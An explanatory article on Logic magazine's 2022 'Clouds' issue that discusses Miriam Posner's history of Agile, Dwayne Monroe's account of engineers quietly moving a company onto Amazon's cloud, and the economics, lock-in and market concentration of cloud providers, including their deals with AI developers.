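# Logic Magazine's "Clouds" Issue (2022) on Cloud Computing and Who Controls It

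## The magazine, the 2022 issue and its theme

"Clouds" is the sixteenth issue of *Logic*, a small American print magazine about technology, and its articles are dated 27 March 2022. The title refers first to cloud computing, the practice of renting processing, storage and software over a network and paying for what one uses. In *Seeding the Cloud*, the issue's essay on that subject, the engineer Dwayne Monroe (2022) argues that engineers brought the cloud into companies from below and so helped a few large firms gather the world's computing power. The editors also had other clouds in mind, including wildfire smoke and muddled thinking.

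### The magazine

Jim Fingal, Christa Hartsock, Ben Tarnoff, Xiaowei Wang and Moira Weigel founded Logic. They had settled on the idea before the 2016 US presidential election and published the first issue after it. In *hello world*, the letter that opened that issue, Fingal, Hartsock and colleagues called for writing that would make the Trump administration's uses of technology understandable, both piecemeal and dramatic.

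The founders also complained about journalism, in a manifesto that accompanied the letter. (Hugging Face's *logic magazine raw*, a dataset of the magazine's articles, includes the text.) They wrote that overworked reporters took anecdotes from company publicists that explained nothing, and that gadget reviews read like advertising copy. They wanted to ask how the tools work, who pays for them and builds them, and who gets richer or poorer because of them. Those are reasonable questions to ask about cloud computing, and it is fair to judge "Clouds" by how well its writers answer them.

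Logic was a tiny operation, with a first print run of 500 copies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions* (2017). Five years later, subscriptions were still its only source of revenue and most of the core team worked unpaid, according to *Logic(s)*, J. Khadijah Abdurahman and Xiaowei Wang's 2022 announcement of a change of leadership. The magazine did pay its contributors. Abdurahman and Wang also credit the founders with a commitment to "an anti-capitalist framework", and the magazine had ties to people organizing inside technology companies. In AJ+'s *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement*, an interview with Weigel, the interviewer calls Logic "sort of symbiotic" with their growing movement. The writers in "Clouds" are therefore likely to start out suspicious of large companies. That is a reason to check their factual claims against people who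 don't share the outlook, though it doesn't make those claims wrong.

"Clouds" belongs to the last full year under the original leadership. The issue before it, "Beacons" (December 2021), combined poetry, visual art and science fiction with long essays, and Abdurahman and Wang describe it as a pilot for what they planned to do next. They took over in January 2023, renamed the magazine Logic(s), and published their first issue, *supa dupa skies (move slow and heal things)*, that May. According to Incite's *Logic(s) Magazine*, Incite, a center at Columbia University, committed to three years of administrative and other support for the relaunch, and the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network provided funds. In 2026 the magazine was still selling subscriptions for two issues a year, and the newest issue on its web shop's *Digital* page was number 23, "Land".

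### What happens when a customer opens a shop's website

The customer's browser sends a request over the internet to a server, a computer that answers requests from many users at once. The server runs the shop's program, which looks up goods and prices in a database, often on another server, and sends back a page. Hundreds of other customers may request pages in the same second, and each request uses some of the server's memory and processing capacity. When too many requests arrive together, the pages load slowly or not at all.

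The server stands in a data center, a building that houses servers with their storage, network, power and cooling equipment. A shop that keeps its own servers in its own data center runs its website on-premises. It has to buy enough servers for the busiest days of the year. Suppose it needs four servers for fifty weeks and twenty for the two weeks before Christmas. It must own twenty, and sixteen of them are idle for the other fifty weeks.

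With cloud computing, the shop rents the machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and reaches them over the internet. It can also rent a database that the provider maintains. Software starts more rented servers when demand rises and shuts them down when it falls, which engineers call elasticity.

Much of the appeal of renting is that a company pays only for the servers it needs each week. If it needs four servers for fifty weeks of the year and twenty for the other two, it rents 240 server-weeks. Owning twenty servers all year comes to 1,040. Renting is therefore cheaper as long as a rented week costs less than about 4.3 times as much as a week of an owned server, leaving aside wages, storage and network charges, which could change the result in either direction. A company whose demand hardly varies needs the same number of servers all year, so renting saves it money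 only if the provider can run a server for less than the company could and passes on some of the saving.

Providers can do this partly because they pool customers. The same machines can serve a shop that is busy in December and a tax adviser who is busy in spring. Pooling works better with more customers and machines, which is one reason the largest cloud data centers have grown to what the industry calls hyperscale, with buildings full of servers that the provider designs and runs as a single system. The shop's customer sees none of this, because the page looks the same wherever it comes from.

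### The editors' theme

Logic's editors write in *Issue 16*, the magazine's shop listing for "Clouds", that clouds make vague metaphors because their dimensions shift and their edges are indistinct. But computing needs metaphors, they write, because it is hard to describe what goes on inside or between computers without them. People drawing technical diagrams used a cloud symbol for telephone or computer networks as early as 1970. Today the cloud is the "master metaphor" for a "global archipelago of warehouses" that together coordinate most of the world's computing power.

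In a network diagram, an engineer could draw the office's own machines individually and use a cloud to represent an outside network, whose inner workings didn't matter to the drawing. The cloud then stood for the connection between computers. The word now mostly means the computers at the far end of that connection, which have owners and physical locations.

The editors give no figure for "most of the world's computing power". They write that the warehouses "coordinate" this power, which is a weaker claim than saying they contain it. A phone, for example, does a good deal of processing itself but still depends on a distant server for what it shows.

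Critics often treat the vague metaphor of the cloud as a disguise. *An Invisible, Ubiquitously Productive Presence* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali as writing that the cloud suggests a presence "floating over the earthly realm", when cloud computing takes a vast infrastructure. Tim Othold, in *Weather or Not*, a scholarly article on digital clouds, treats the cloud as a deliberately vague concept and doesn't think the metaphor simply contradicts the technology. Othold contrasts it with the older metaphor of the network, which people can map as points and the lines between them, whereas they understand a cloud more by what it does.

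Othold's point fits the shop, which has no particular machine to point to once it rents elastic servers, and the number of machines working for it may change within the hour. "Cloud" is a fairly accurate word for the engineer who uses the service, but a bad one for anyone who wants to know who owns the machines, where they are or what they consume. Logic's editors had raised the question of ownership three issues earlier, in *Issue 13*, "Distribution", where they wrote that users anywhere could borrow processing from servers in the forests of Oregon or the mountains of Guizhou, in China, but that "just a handful of companies" owned those servers. The statement for "Clouds" doesn't mention ownership, but Monroe's essay discusses it.

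The editors described the theme more broadly when they asked for contributions. Logic's *Call for Pitches* for the issue, which closed on 8 November, links the warehouses to "other kinds of cloudiness". These include clouds of smoke, meaning both wildfires and vaporware (products that a company announces and does not deliver), and clouded thinking, such as boosterism and "bourgeois idealism". The published statement omits these examples and refers only to "tech's many clouds" and the interesting, hopeful or destructive shapes they make. Contributors had plenty of room to interpret the theme. The engineer Spencer Chang, for example, who kept a copy of the call on a personal website, drafted a pitch that did not mention data centers and was about software that its users could reshape for themselves.

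The editors wanted pitches of about two short paragraphs, with as much specific detail as possible about how the thing works "at the most intimate level." The detail could be technical or reported, and it served partly to show that the writer was the right person for the piece. The editors also wanted the piece to explain the stakes by answering the question "so what?" early on and again later, because most readers would start with no interest in the subject. Monroe's essay and Miriam Posner's essay in the issue both meet these requests by beginning with a job the author once had and a problem that the people there were trying to solve.

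### Miriam Posner on Agile

Posner, an assistant professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had also written for Logic's first issue. Her contribution to "Clouds", *Agile and the Long Crisis of Software* (Posner, 2022), is about the history of Agile, not cloud computing. Agile is a method for managing programmers that Posner first encountered while working in a library. An Agile team breaks its work into the smallest possible pieces, scores each piece for effort in "story points", and works in "sprints", typically of two weeks. It meets every morning standing up, to keep the meeting short. Managers can watch a graph of the team's "velocity", the rate at which it finishes tasks.

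Posner argues that managers have tried for decades to make programming predictable, and that each attempt has ended in a crisis. In the early years, most experts thought coding was routine work. Analysts designed the system and coders only translated the design for the machine, but the translation turned out to be intellectually demanding. By the mid-1960s the United States had at least 100,000 programmers, commentators saw an immediate need for 50,000 more, and managers resented specialists whose projects never matched cost estimates. A 1968 NATO conference encouraged programmers to think of themselves as "software engineers", in the hope that engineering methods would bring order.

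Managers then organized the work in a way that critics later named "waterfall". The whole project was planned in advance as a series of steps, and programmers finished and tested each step before beginning the next. This suited the hierarchy of a large company but worked badly for software, because requirements changed during the work and the plan stayed fixed. Posner cites a consultant's estimate that in the early 1990s the average application took three years to go from idea to finished product.

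In February 2001 seventeen men met at a ski resort in Utah and wrote the Agile Manifesto, in which they valued working software over comprehensive documentation and responding to change over following a plan. Posner finds their demands curious, because qualified developers were scarce and might have held out for a union or for ownership of what they wrote, but they asked for conditions in which they could do better work. Most large companies hesitated to adopt Agile until the 2010s, since it meant giving up some control. By then fast internet connections had made it more attractive, because a company that used to mail out updates on disks once a year could release several a day. Planview, an Agile consultancy, reported that more than half of development teams called themselves Agile between 2012 and 2015, though the figure is best treated as rough because the firm has a commercial interest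 in it.

The last part of the essay describes how managers took the method back. Developers told Posner that the morning meeting had become a daily occasion to justify their salaries. Engineers first used story points to control how much work they took on, but managers now use them to assess performance. One engineer's former employer multiplied the points by a fixed number to get a delivery date. The software engineer Yvonne Lam grants that Agile lets developers decide how to do their work, but says they sometimes want the freedom to say "this is the wrong work". Lam also describes a "chain of deniability" in which a team cuts a product into such small pieces that nobody takes full responsibility for the whole.

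The historical half of Posner's argument is better supported than the half about the present. For the history, she can draw on scholars such as Nathan Ensmenger and Stuart Shapiro. For the present, she has a handful of interviews and some published complaints by practitioners, which show that the grievances exist but not how common they are, or whether developers using other methods are any happier. Posner also wonders whether Agile contributed to scandals such as Facebook's, where teams worked single-mindedly to raise user engagement, but the essay has no case in which the method, rather than the company's goal, did the damage. Such a case would be hard to find, because Agile is defined so loosely that it is difficult to blame or defend. The developer Jan Wischweh complains in the essay that any practice people dislike is dismissed as not real Agile.

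The essay found readers among the people it describes. *Programmers, Managers, Agile, and Failures*, a thread about it on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, drew 152 comments. Posner ends hopefully, with some interviewees' suggestion that teams that really do organize themselves and speak openly might go on to organize as workers.

Lam's distinction is useful for reading Monroe. Developers make technical choices about a project's languages, frameworks and structure, while somebody else decides what the project is for. Choosing whose servers to run it on can look like one more technical choice. An engineer could make that choice to meet a deadline, sometimes without asking anyone, and nobody was responsible for considering what would happen if engineers everywhere did the same.

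## How engineers brought the cloud into companies: Dwayne Monroe's essay

Dwayne Monroe began a career in the 1990s by installing servers for large companies, which meant bolting machines into racks, wiring them to the network and working with cooling engineers to keep the room cold. The author note in Logic describes Monroe as "a cloud technologist and aspiring Marxist theorist of technology". *Seeding the Cloud* draws on both interests. It tells the story of a badly overloaded website and argues that engineers, not executives, gave the big cloud providers their start.

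### The Libros case

In the early 2010s Monroe worked for a company that the essay calls Libros, which ran a book-ordering website from its own data center. The site grew more popular every year, and its servers became more overloaded each busy season. Pages loaded slowly, orders went missing and customers complained. Executives demanded a solution but would not spend a few million dollars on new servers. Even if they had, demand could have outgrown the new servers by the time the engineers installed them.

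A colleague tentatively suggested Elastic Beanstalk, a service from Amazon. The team knew Amazon as a bookseller and had no idea what an elastic beanstalk was. Amazon had started renting out computing through its AWS division in 2006 and launched Beanstalk on 19 January 2011, so these events can't have happened earlier. AWS (2011) explained that developers only had to upload their program. Beanstalk found servers for it, divided the visitors among them, added or removed servers as demand changed and checked that they were working. Customers paid for the servers they used and nothing extra for Beanstalk, so a team could try it without having to request millions.

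Management did not trust the cloud, so the engineers worked in secret. They designed a version of the site that would run on Amazon's servers, agreed with the networking team on a way to redirect customers' requests there, and prepared a way to switch back if it failed. They tested it late at night, when few customers were online. The tests went well, but the engineers couldn't be sure of the system until it had handled a real rush. When one came, the service added servers as orders rose and removed them as orders fell, and for the first time in years nobody complained. Managers were pleased with the result, and some time later the engineers told them the reason. The managers were dubious at first, but the middle managers no longer had to answer to executives for each season's complaints, and Monroe recalls that everyone ended up looking good.

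The essay leaves out details that a manager would want to know, including who paid Amazon's bill while management was unaware and whether anyone responsible for customers' data had agreed to send it to another company's machines. Because Libros is an invented name, outsiders can't check the story.

### How elasticity works

In an elastic service, software repeatedly measures how hard the servers are working, compares the average with a target the engineers have chosen, and calculates how many servers would bring it back to that target. It then starts or stops servers to reach that number. A load balancer, which sits between the visitors and the servers, spreads the requests over the new set of machines, as AWS's *Load balancer for your Elastic Beanstalk environment* describes.

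The usual rule for the calculation is:

new number of servers = current number × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

If ten servers are running at 80% of their capacity and the target is 50%, the software starts six more, because ten times 80 divided by 50 is 16. The same work is then spread across sixteen servers, each running at half capacity. Engineers set the target well below 100% because demand may keep rising during the minutes a new server takes to start.

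Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives this rule with some practical additions. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, counts running copies of a program rather than servers. By default, it repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and does nothing if the load is within 10% of the target, which in the example means between 45% and 55%. It is also slower to remove capacity than to add it, because it uses the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes. Without that delay, if the load on the sixteen servers briefly dropped to 20%, Kubernetes would cut them to seven, and the next burst of customers would overload those seven.

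Beanstalk's standard setting is cruder. It adds capacity when the average server sends out more than 6 MB of data over five minutes and removes capacity when the figure falls below 2 MB, according to AWS's *Auto Scaling triggers for your Elastic Beanstalk environment*. Engineers can choose another measure, and sometimes need to, because a site that does heavy calculation but sends little data could become very slow without reaching 6 MB. Adding servers also doesn't help if they are all waiting for the same overloaded database.

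### Renting against owning

Libros had a busy season and a quiet one, so the arithmetic for the shop with a Christmas rush applies to it too. A hypothetical company that needs 100 servers for 4 weeks of the year and 20 for the other 48 would have to own 100 servers all year, or 5,200 server-weeks, but could rent only the 1,360 server-weeks it needs. Renting is cheaper as long as a rented server-week costs less than about 3.8 times as much as an owned one.

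Weinman (2016), in *Cloudonomics*, gives the general rule for when renting servers is cheaper than owning them. An owner pays for the peak number of servers, P, the whole time. A renter pays only for the average number in use, A, but each server costs U times as much as owning one. Renting is therefore cheaper when P ÷ A is greater than U. O'Reilly's *If Clouds Are More Expensive*, an extract from Weinman's book on the subject, applies this to cars. Somebody who needs a car one day in thirty should rent, even if a day's rental costs twenty times as much as a day of ownership.

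Weinman adds that a mixture of owned and rented servers is cheapest for most kinds of variable demand. In the invented company, 20 servers are busy all year and the other 80 are busy for only 4 weeks. The company should own the 20 if renting costs any more than owning, and rent the 80 unless renting costs more than 13 times as much. The table compares the choices when a rented week costs twice as much as an owned one.

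| Choice | Server-weeks owned | Server-weeks rented | Total cost, in owned server-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 100 servers | 5,200 | 0 | 5,200 |
| Rent everything | 0 | 1,360 | 2,720 |
| Own 20, rent 80 at the peak | 1,040 | 320 | 1,680 |

These sums leave out network charges and wages, and they assume that the company switches off what it doesn't need, which many companies don't do. Flexera (2026), which surveyed 753 people responsible for cloud decisions, puts wasted cloud spending at 29%. At that rate, the invented company would pay for about 1,915 server-weeks to get its 1,360, and the break-even price would fall from 3.8 to 2.7 times the cost of owning. Flexera sells software for controlling cloud costs, so its figure may be too high.

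How much demand varies depends on the business. *A View of Cloud Computing*, an early and influential article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average, for which the break-even price of renting is only 1.7 times the cost of owning. But it also reports that peak demand for many services is two to ten times the average, and that servers in ordinary data centers were only 5% to 20% busy. Another reason to rent, according to the article, is that customers who get bad service may leave for good, and a company can't always buy servers quickly enough to keep them. Animoto, an online service, went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days after it became available through Facebook. What happened at Libros was closer to this. Its executives had already refused to buy servers, so the engineers had to choose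 between renting and losing orders for another season.

With steady demand, P ÷ A is only 1, so renting loses its advantage unless the provider is cheaper per server. In *How the Cloud Reshaped the Internet*, an interview with the podcast host Paris Marx, Monroe describes a case he saw, a fashion house with 3,000 database servers in its own data center. Amazon persuaded the company to move everything to its cloud, and the company's bills went up because a cloud provider measures and charges for every item of use.

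The fashion house may not be unusual. *Usage patterns and the economics of the public cloud* (2017) found very little variation in demand at cloud data centers. That could mean that customers' peaks come at different times and even out, which is how pooling is supposed to work. It could also mean that many customers keep the same servers running day and night and pay for flexibility they hardly use.

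### Companies that moved back

The best-documented recent case is 37signals, which makes the project-management program Basecamp and the email service HEY. Its co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson (2024) reports in *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years* that the company had moved seven applications off AWS and cut its cloud bill from $3.2 million a year to $1.3 million. It spent about $700,000 on servers, which the savings covered in a few months, and the team that ran the systems stayed the same size.

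The remaining $1.3 million paid for storing nearly 10 petabytes of files with Amazon. Hansson (2025) writes in *It's five grand a day to miss our S3 exit* that the storage bill had reached almost $1.5 million a year and that the company planned to leave when its contract ended that June. The Stack reports that the replacement equipment cost $1.5 million, that Hansson expected to pay under $200,000 a year after that, and that AWS waived a $250,000 charge for moving the data out.

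37signals had an advantage because it already had space and power for the new machines in data centers it was using, and its engineers knew how to run them. Hansson still recommends the cloud to very young companies and to those with enormous swings in load, which fits Weinman's rule.

Surveys make the movement sound much larger. In one reported by Virtualization Review (2026), 66% of respondents said their organizations had moved AI work from the public cloud to on-premises or private systems in the previous year. *SA companies are shunning public cloud for AI workloads* (Davison, 2026) reports that Wakefield Research questioned 1,500 technical staff in nine markets for the survey, which was commissioned by Cloudera, a data software company whose products run in both settings. The 66% counts a company that moved one small project the same as a company that moved everything. *Cloud Repatriation*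 (Bradshaw, 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that about 80% of companies expected to bring back some computing or storage within a year, but only about 8% were moving entire workloads. Bradshaw also warns that many of the loudest sources on the subject sell equipment to companies leaving the public cloud.

Moving back from the cloud isn't new either. In a 2021 survey that S&P Global describes, 48% of respondents had moved something off the largest providers' clouds in the previous year, and the share had been higher in 2016. The cloud business grew throughout this period. Most of these companies seem to be renting cloud capacity for variable workloads and using their own machines for steady ones.

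Owning servers has also become more expensive in 2026. Constellation Research's *Memory price surge may crimp on-premise AI, data center deployments* (2026) warned in January that rising memory costs would raise server prices, and IDC (2026) expected memory supplies to stay tight through 2027. Cloud providers buy memory too, so the effect on the choice between owning and renting depends on how much of the increase they pass on to customers.

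### What managers feared, and what engineers gained and lost

Monroe attributes the distrust at Libros to Amazon's reputation as a company that delivered books and to managers' fear of losing control. An executive who knew nothing about computers could still walk into the company's data center, feel the cold, see the blinking lights and know where the money had gone. In the interview, Monroe also points to self-interest. Chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's computing, drew much of their standing from the millions they spent on servers, and they would lose that standing if the company rented servers instead.

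A "no cloud" policy could protect an executive's position and still be a sensible precaution. In the interview, which is fairer to the managers than the essay is, Monroe says security teams had legitimate concerns, because in the early years providers lacked the certifications that would have let customers judge their security. *A View of Cloud Computing* also lists reliability, the difficulty of getting data back out and confidentiality first among the obstacles, though it points out that few companies' own systems were as reliable as the cloud.

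Engineers who maintained servers or administered systems and databases feared that the cloud would take their jobs, and Monroe thinks they had reason to. Others, including Monroe, were relieved after years of losing weekends and dates to failing machines. Engineers also no longer had to forecast each year how many servers to buy, a forecast that in Monroe's experience was always wrong. The site failed if they guessed too low, and if they guessed too high, managers wanted to know why they had spent $10 million on processors that did almost nothing.

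It is harder to say how many jobs the cloud removed. Monroe recalls a medical billing company with around $500 million in revenue that gave up its data center hoping to save on high salaries, but found it still needed well-paid people. Hansson's company left the cloud without having to hire anyone, and he says most of the work had been necessary in the cloud too. At these two companies, moving the servers changed the number of staff less than people had expected. But neither case shows much about the people who installed and repaired the machines. That work still exists, and much of it now takes place in the cloud providers' buildings.

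### Did the cloud come from below?

Monroe claims that engineers "typically" brought in the cloud quietly or against management's objections, which is much more than the Libros story can support. One person's story can show what the engineers wanted, how they got around the rules and why their managers forgave them, but not how often this happened. The stories people tell are also a biased sample, since an engineer whose secret project lost a day's orders is less likely to write an essay about it.

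Amazon's own sales effort gives Monroe some support, because the company was selling to developers before it had won over the people who approved budgets. All Things Distributed's *AWS Elastic Beanstalk* (2011), the launch post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, describes a customer who wanted to run some small programs on AWS but couldn't be bothered to choose servers and set up load balancing, which is a developer's complaint. An industry analyst's post from the same month, CloudPundit's *Amazon's Elastic Beanstalk* (2011), concluded that the service made it easier for developers to get started, and that later versions might help Amazon serve "the more traditional IT buyer".

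The way companies bought equipment also helped. In the interview, Monroe describes departments that needed a system immediately and engineers who had no approval for new servers but could put it on AWS that day. Amazon's first such service, in 2006, rented out only storage, so developers could run a program on their company's own servers and keep its files with Amazon, without asking management for more disks each time they ran out of space. Some engineers may still work this way. Flexera finds that companies often end up using several providers unintentionally, and lists mergers and application teams working separately as possible causes.

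But from the beginning, some decisions to use the cloud were made at the top. In December 2010, a month before Beanstalk went on sale, the US government announced its "Cloud First" policy, which told federal agencies to choose a cloud service for new systems whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. In 2013 the CIA gave AWS a contract, reportedly worth $600 million, to build a cloud for the intelligence agencies. Startup founders also chose the cloud openly, because they had no money for servers and no existing data center to protect. And when Microsoft became a serious competitor, it sold its cloud to companies that already ran its software in their offices and data centers, arguing that they already knew Microsoft.

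Monroe's other examples also suggest that management drove the move to the cloud. Amazon persuaded the fashion house to move its 3,000 servers, and the billing company gave up its data center to save money. Monroe later worked as a consultant on "cloud transformation", meeting with chief information officers to calm their fears. By the time of the interview, Monroe says, such executives were losing their jobs for resisting the cloud.

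The evidence fits a narrower version of the thesis, that engineers were often the first to use the cloud at established companies and executives later made most of the large commitments. The difference matters for the guilt that runs through the essay, where Monroe writes that workers "laid the foundation" for the power of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A trial on one website shows a company that the cloud works, but it earns the provider little compared with a contract for a whole data center. If the engineers at Libros had obeyed the rules, their managers would probably have heard about the cloud a few years later from a salesperson or a consultant.

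## Computing power in the hands of Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Monroe's guilt about the cloud makes sense only if the cloud did some harm, regardless of who brought it into companies. Monroe sees the harm as political: as organizations moved their work to rented servers, a few companies gained a kind of power that nobody had when customers ran their own servers.

### Monroe's argument

The argument fills only a few paragraphs of the essay, and Monroe doesn't set it out in steps. With some help from the interview with Paris Marx, it comes to roughly this:

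1. Computing is an industrial process, and data centers are part of the equipment with which a capitalist economy produces things.
2. A few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own more and more of the world's data center capacity.
3. Their executives and investors therefore decide what that capacity does.
4. Computing is a means of commanding and controlling people.
5. So these executives and investors hold political power.

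Marxists divide society into a base and a superstructure. The base is how a society produces things, including its tools, its workers and who owns what. It shapes the superstructure of law, politics and culture, which helps keep the base in place. Monroe puts data centers in the base, as part of the "mode of production", and stresses that they are made from mined minerals, forged metal and plastic. On this view, the cloud is a heavy industry, and its owners matter as railway owners once did. A reader can accept this without being a Marxist. In the interview, Monroe compares the providers with AT&T, the telephone company the US government broke up out of concern about its control of something the whole country needed.

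The claim that owners decide what computing does is weak. A shop that rents a server chooses what to run on it. The provider sets the price, chooses which services to offer and where to build, and can turn a customer away. This gives the provider a good deal of power, but less than the essay suggests. Monroe accepts in the interview that providers won't cut customers off on a whim, and likens their position to Microsoft's in the 1990s, when nearly every business had to pay for Microsoft's software and people spoke of a "Microsoft tax".

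As an example of control over people, Monroe writes that without the cloud Amazon could not monitor its delivery drivers or automate parts of its warehouse management. But Amazon would want servers for that even if it had never rented any out. The example shows what a large employer can do with many computers, but not that renting them out gives Amazon control over its customers. It fits better with another of Monroe's points, that firms of every size can now rent the same ability to watch and direct their workers.

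### What providers gain from their customers

In *How Cloud Services Allow Tech Titans to Act as Knowledge and Information Gatekeepers*, the political economist Cecilia Rikap makes a stronger case that providers have power over the companies that rent from them. Customers pay what Rikap calls intellectual rents for technology they can use but not inspect. Siemens, the European leader in AI patents, launched a cloud platform for data from the machines it sells, and within a year AWS had taken over part of the platform's development. Siemens's engineers can't read the code they rent, so they learn little from it. Meanwhile, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all entered Siemens's medical business.

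Rikap also argues that providers can see which customers are using more storage and processing, and so learn early which businesses to fund, buy or copy. Microsoft paid $19.7 billion for Nuance, a medical transcription company that already ran services on Microsoft's cloud. Elastic sold its search software through AWS until AWS began offering its own version.

These cases show dependence more clearly than spying. Nuance was a listed company whose accounts anyone could read, and Rikap has no evidence that Microsoft learned anything more from its servers. Elastic had published its code for others to use, so AWS needed no secret knowledge to compete with it. Still, a company is in a bad position when a supplier it has depended on for years enters its market, whether or not anyone looked at the company's usage data.

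### Why a few providers dominate

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, investigated the causes of concentration and published its decision in July 2025. According to its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic rented computing in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google had 5% to 10%.

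One cause is that a new provider has to pay for data centers, networks and servers before it has many customers, and gets little of the money back if it fails. Another is economies of scale. Suppose the software that runs a cloud costs $1 billion a year to develop and maintain. A provider with five million servers pays $200 per server each year, while one with 100,000 pays $10,000. Customers also prefer a provider with a wide range of services, which a small company can't offer.

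The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud providers each year. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, like the $250,000 that AWS waived for 37signals. Services also differ between providers, so a program that relies on Amazon's database may need rewriting before it runs on Google's, and staff have to learn the new provider's systems.

A rough calculation shows how this lock-in weakens competition. Suppose a company pays its provider $100,000 a month, and moving would cost $600,000 in fees, rewriting software and training. If the company plans three years ahead, a rival would have to save it more than $600,000 ÷ 36, or about $16,700 a month, to recover that cost, so a rival that is 15% cheaper would not win the customer.

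Using several cloud providers doesn't necessarily make a company less dependent on them. Some of Monroe's largest clients used Microsoft for core systems, Amazon for customer-facing systems and Google for data analysis. Because each provider did a different job, leaving any one of them was no easier. Monroe also saw several projects that promised to move programs freely between clouds, but none worked as advertised.

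Microsoft has an additional advantage because many companies can't do without its other software. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do. Customers who already have licenses usually can't use them on AWS or Google. Both practices harm Amazon and Google, so it is too simple to say that the three firms share power.

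Low switching could also mean that customers are content, and many told the CMA that they valued the providers' quality and innovation. But the CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, which is hard to explain if competition is strong. It did not accept every complaint, concluding that free credits for new customers and discounts for committing to spend a certain amount were not harming competition at the time.

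### Fewer and fewer hands?

Monroe wrote in 2022 that computing power was passing into "fewer and fewer hands", and market figures at the time supported this. According to Synergy Research Group's *Huge Cloud Market Still Growing at 34% Per Year* (2022), Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 65% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the first quarter, and the share of all other providers had dropped from 48% to 36% in four years. Virtualization Review's *Two Same-Day Cloud Spending Reports, Same Conclusions* (2022) reports that Canalys, another research firm, put the three companies' combined share at 62%.

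Since then the trend has stalled. In Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the three firms' combined share rises slightly, from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) add up to 61% again.

| Quarter and research firm | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
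| First quarter 2022 (Canalys) | 33% | 21% | 8% | $56 billion |
| Third quarter 2025 (Synergy) | 29% | 20% | 13% | $107 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 (Synergy) | 26% | 19% | 16% | $168 billion |

Some of the apparent decline since 2022 comes from a change in how Synergy Research Group classifies revenue. According to a footnote in its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024), the firm had moved part of Microsoft's revenue into another category, which lowered Microsoft's share. Most likely, the three firms' combined share has hardly changed since 2023, while Google has gained on Amazon. Because the market has grown, the three together now take in about three times as much money as when Monroe's essay appeared.

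New competitors have also arrived. Haranas puts Oracle's share of the market at 4%, up from 3% a year earlier, SpaceX's at 3% and CoreWeave's at 2%. SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, and CoreWeave rents out computers for AI. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue passed $1.5 billion at the end of 2025, though it had almost no cloud business two years earlier, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. The newcomers' gains may not last, as John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of them will struggle to make a profit and that the market will consolidate.

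Market share is also an imperfect measure of what worries Monroe. It is based on spending on rented computing, so it leaves out what companies do on their own servers, including the many that Meta runs for Facebook and Instagram. Including Meta would add a fourth owner to the other three, which would not disperse power much. A company can also earn cloud revenue without owning many servers. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, has 2% of the market in Haranas's figures, but it has rented much of its computing from the largest providers, so some of what its customers pay goes to those providers.

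### Investing in one's own customers

AI has tied the cloud providers to the companies that develop the most advanced models. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Tech Monitor puts Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $2.55 billion.

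The developers had to commit a large part of this money to the investor's own cloud. Suppose a provider invests $1 billion in a developer, which must spend $600 million of it on the provider's servers. The provider gets a stake in the developer and $600 million in revenue, from which it has to cover the cost of the computing. Its cloud business looks bigger, partly because some of its revenue is money it invested. The developer gets computing it might not otherwise have been able to afford, and builds its systems on a cloud that may be hard to leave.

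The investors also received varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to exclude competitors, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). All three also develop their own AI models, as the FTC points out, so each supplies, invests in and competes with its partner. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned that such deals could deprive startups of what they need to build AI and could reveal sensitive information. The FTC's staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

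Later deals loosened these pairings. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS. The same month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which was to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. A developer that can choose between Amazon and Microsoft has more bargaining power than one with a single supplier, though the money still goes to the same few companies.

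Monroe's argument about dependence has held up fairly well for AI developers. The CMA concluded in 2025 that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud, partly because only a few customers, mostly AI developers, rented the specialized computers. That conclusion may be out of date. Haranas reports that Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and TechInsights says generative AI is the main cause of the market's changes.

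### Renting makes it cheaper to start

One argument for the cloud is that it gives computing power to people who never had any, and Monroe's own examples support this. More than a decade before the interview, Monroe worked for a Philadelphia power company that wanted to forecast electricity consumption along the eastern seaboard. The company could build the system because it had enormous capital. Monroe says a few developers could now start a small company and do the same analysis with rented services.

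The machine learning startups in the essay are another example. Monroe complains that they rent computing power they could never have built themselves, and that some sell dubious and harmful products, such as facial recognition for hiring. He therefore blames the cloud both for putting computing in too few hands and for making it too easy to get. Both complaints can be true, since a few companies can own the computers that many others rent. But they need different remedies, because a program that rejects job applicants because of their faces does the same harm on a publicly owned server. The obvious way to stop it is a law about hiring.

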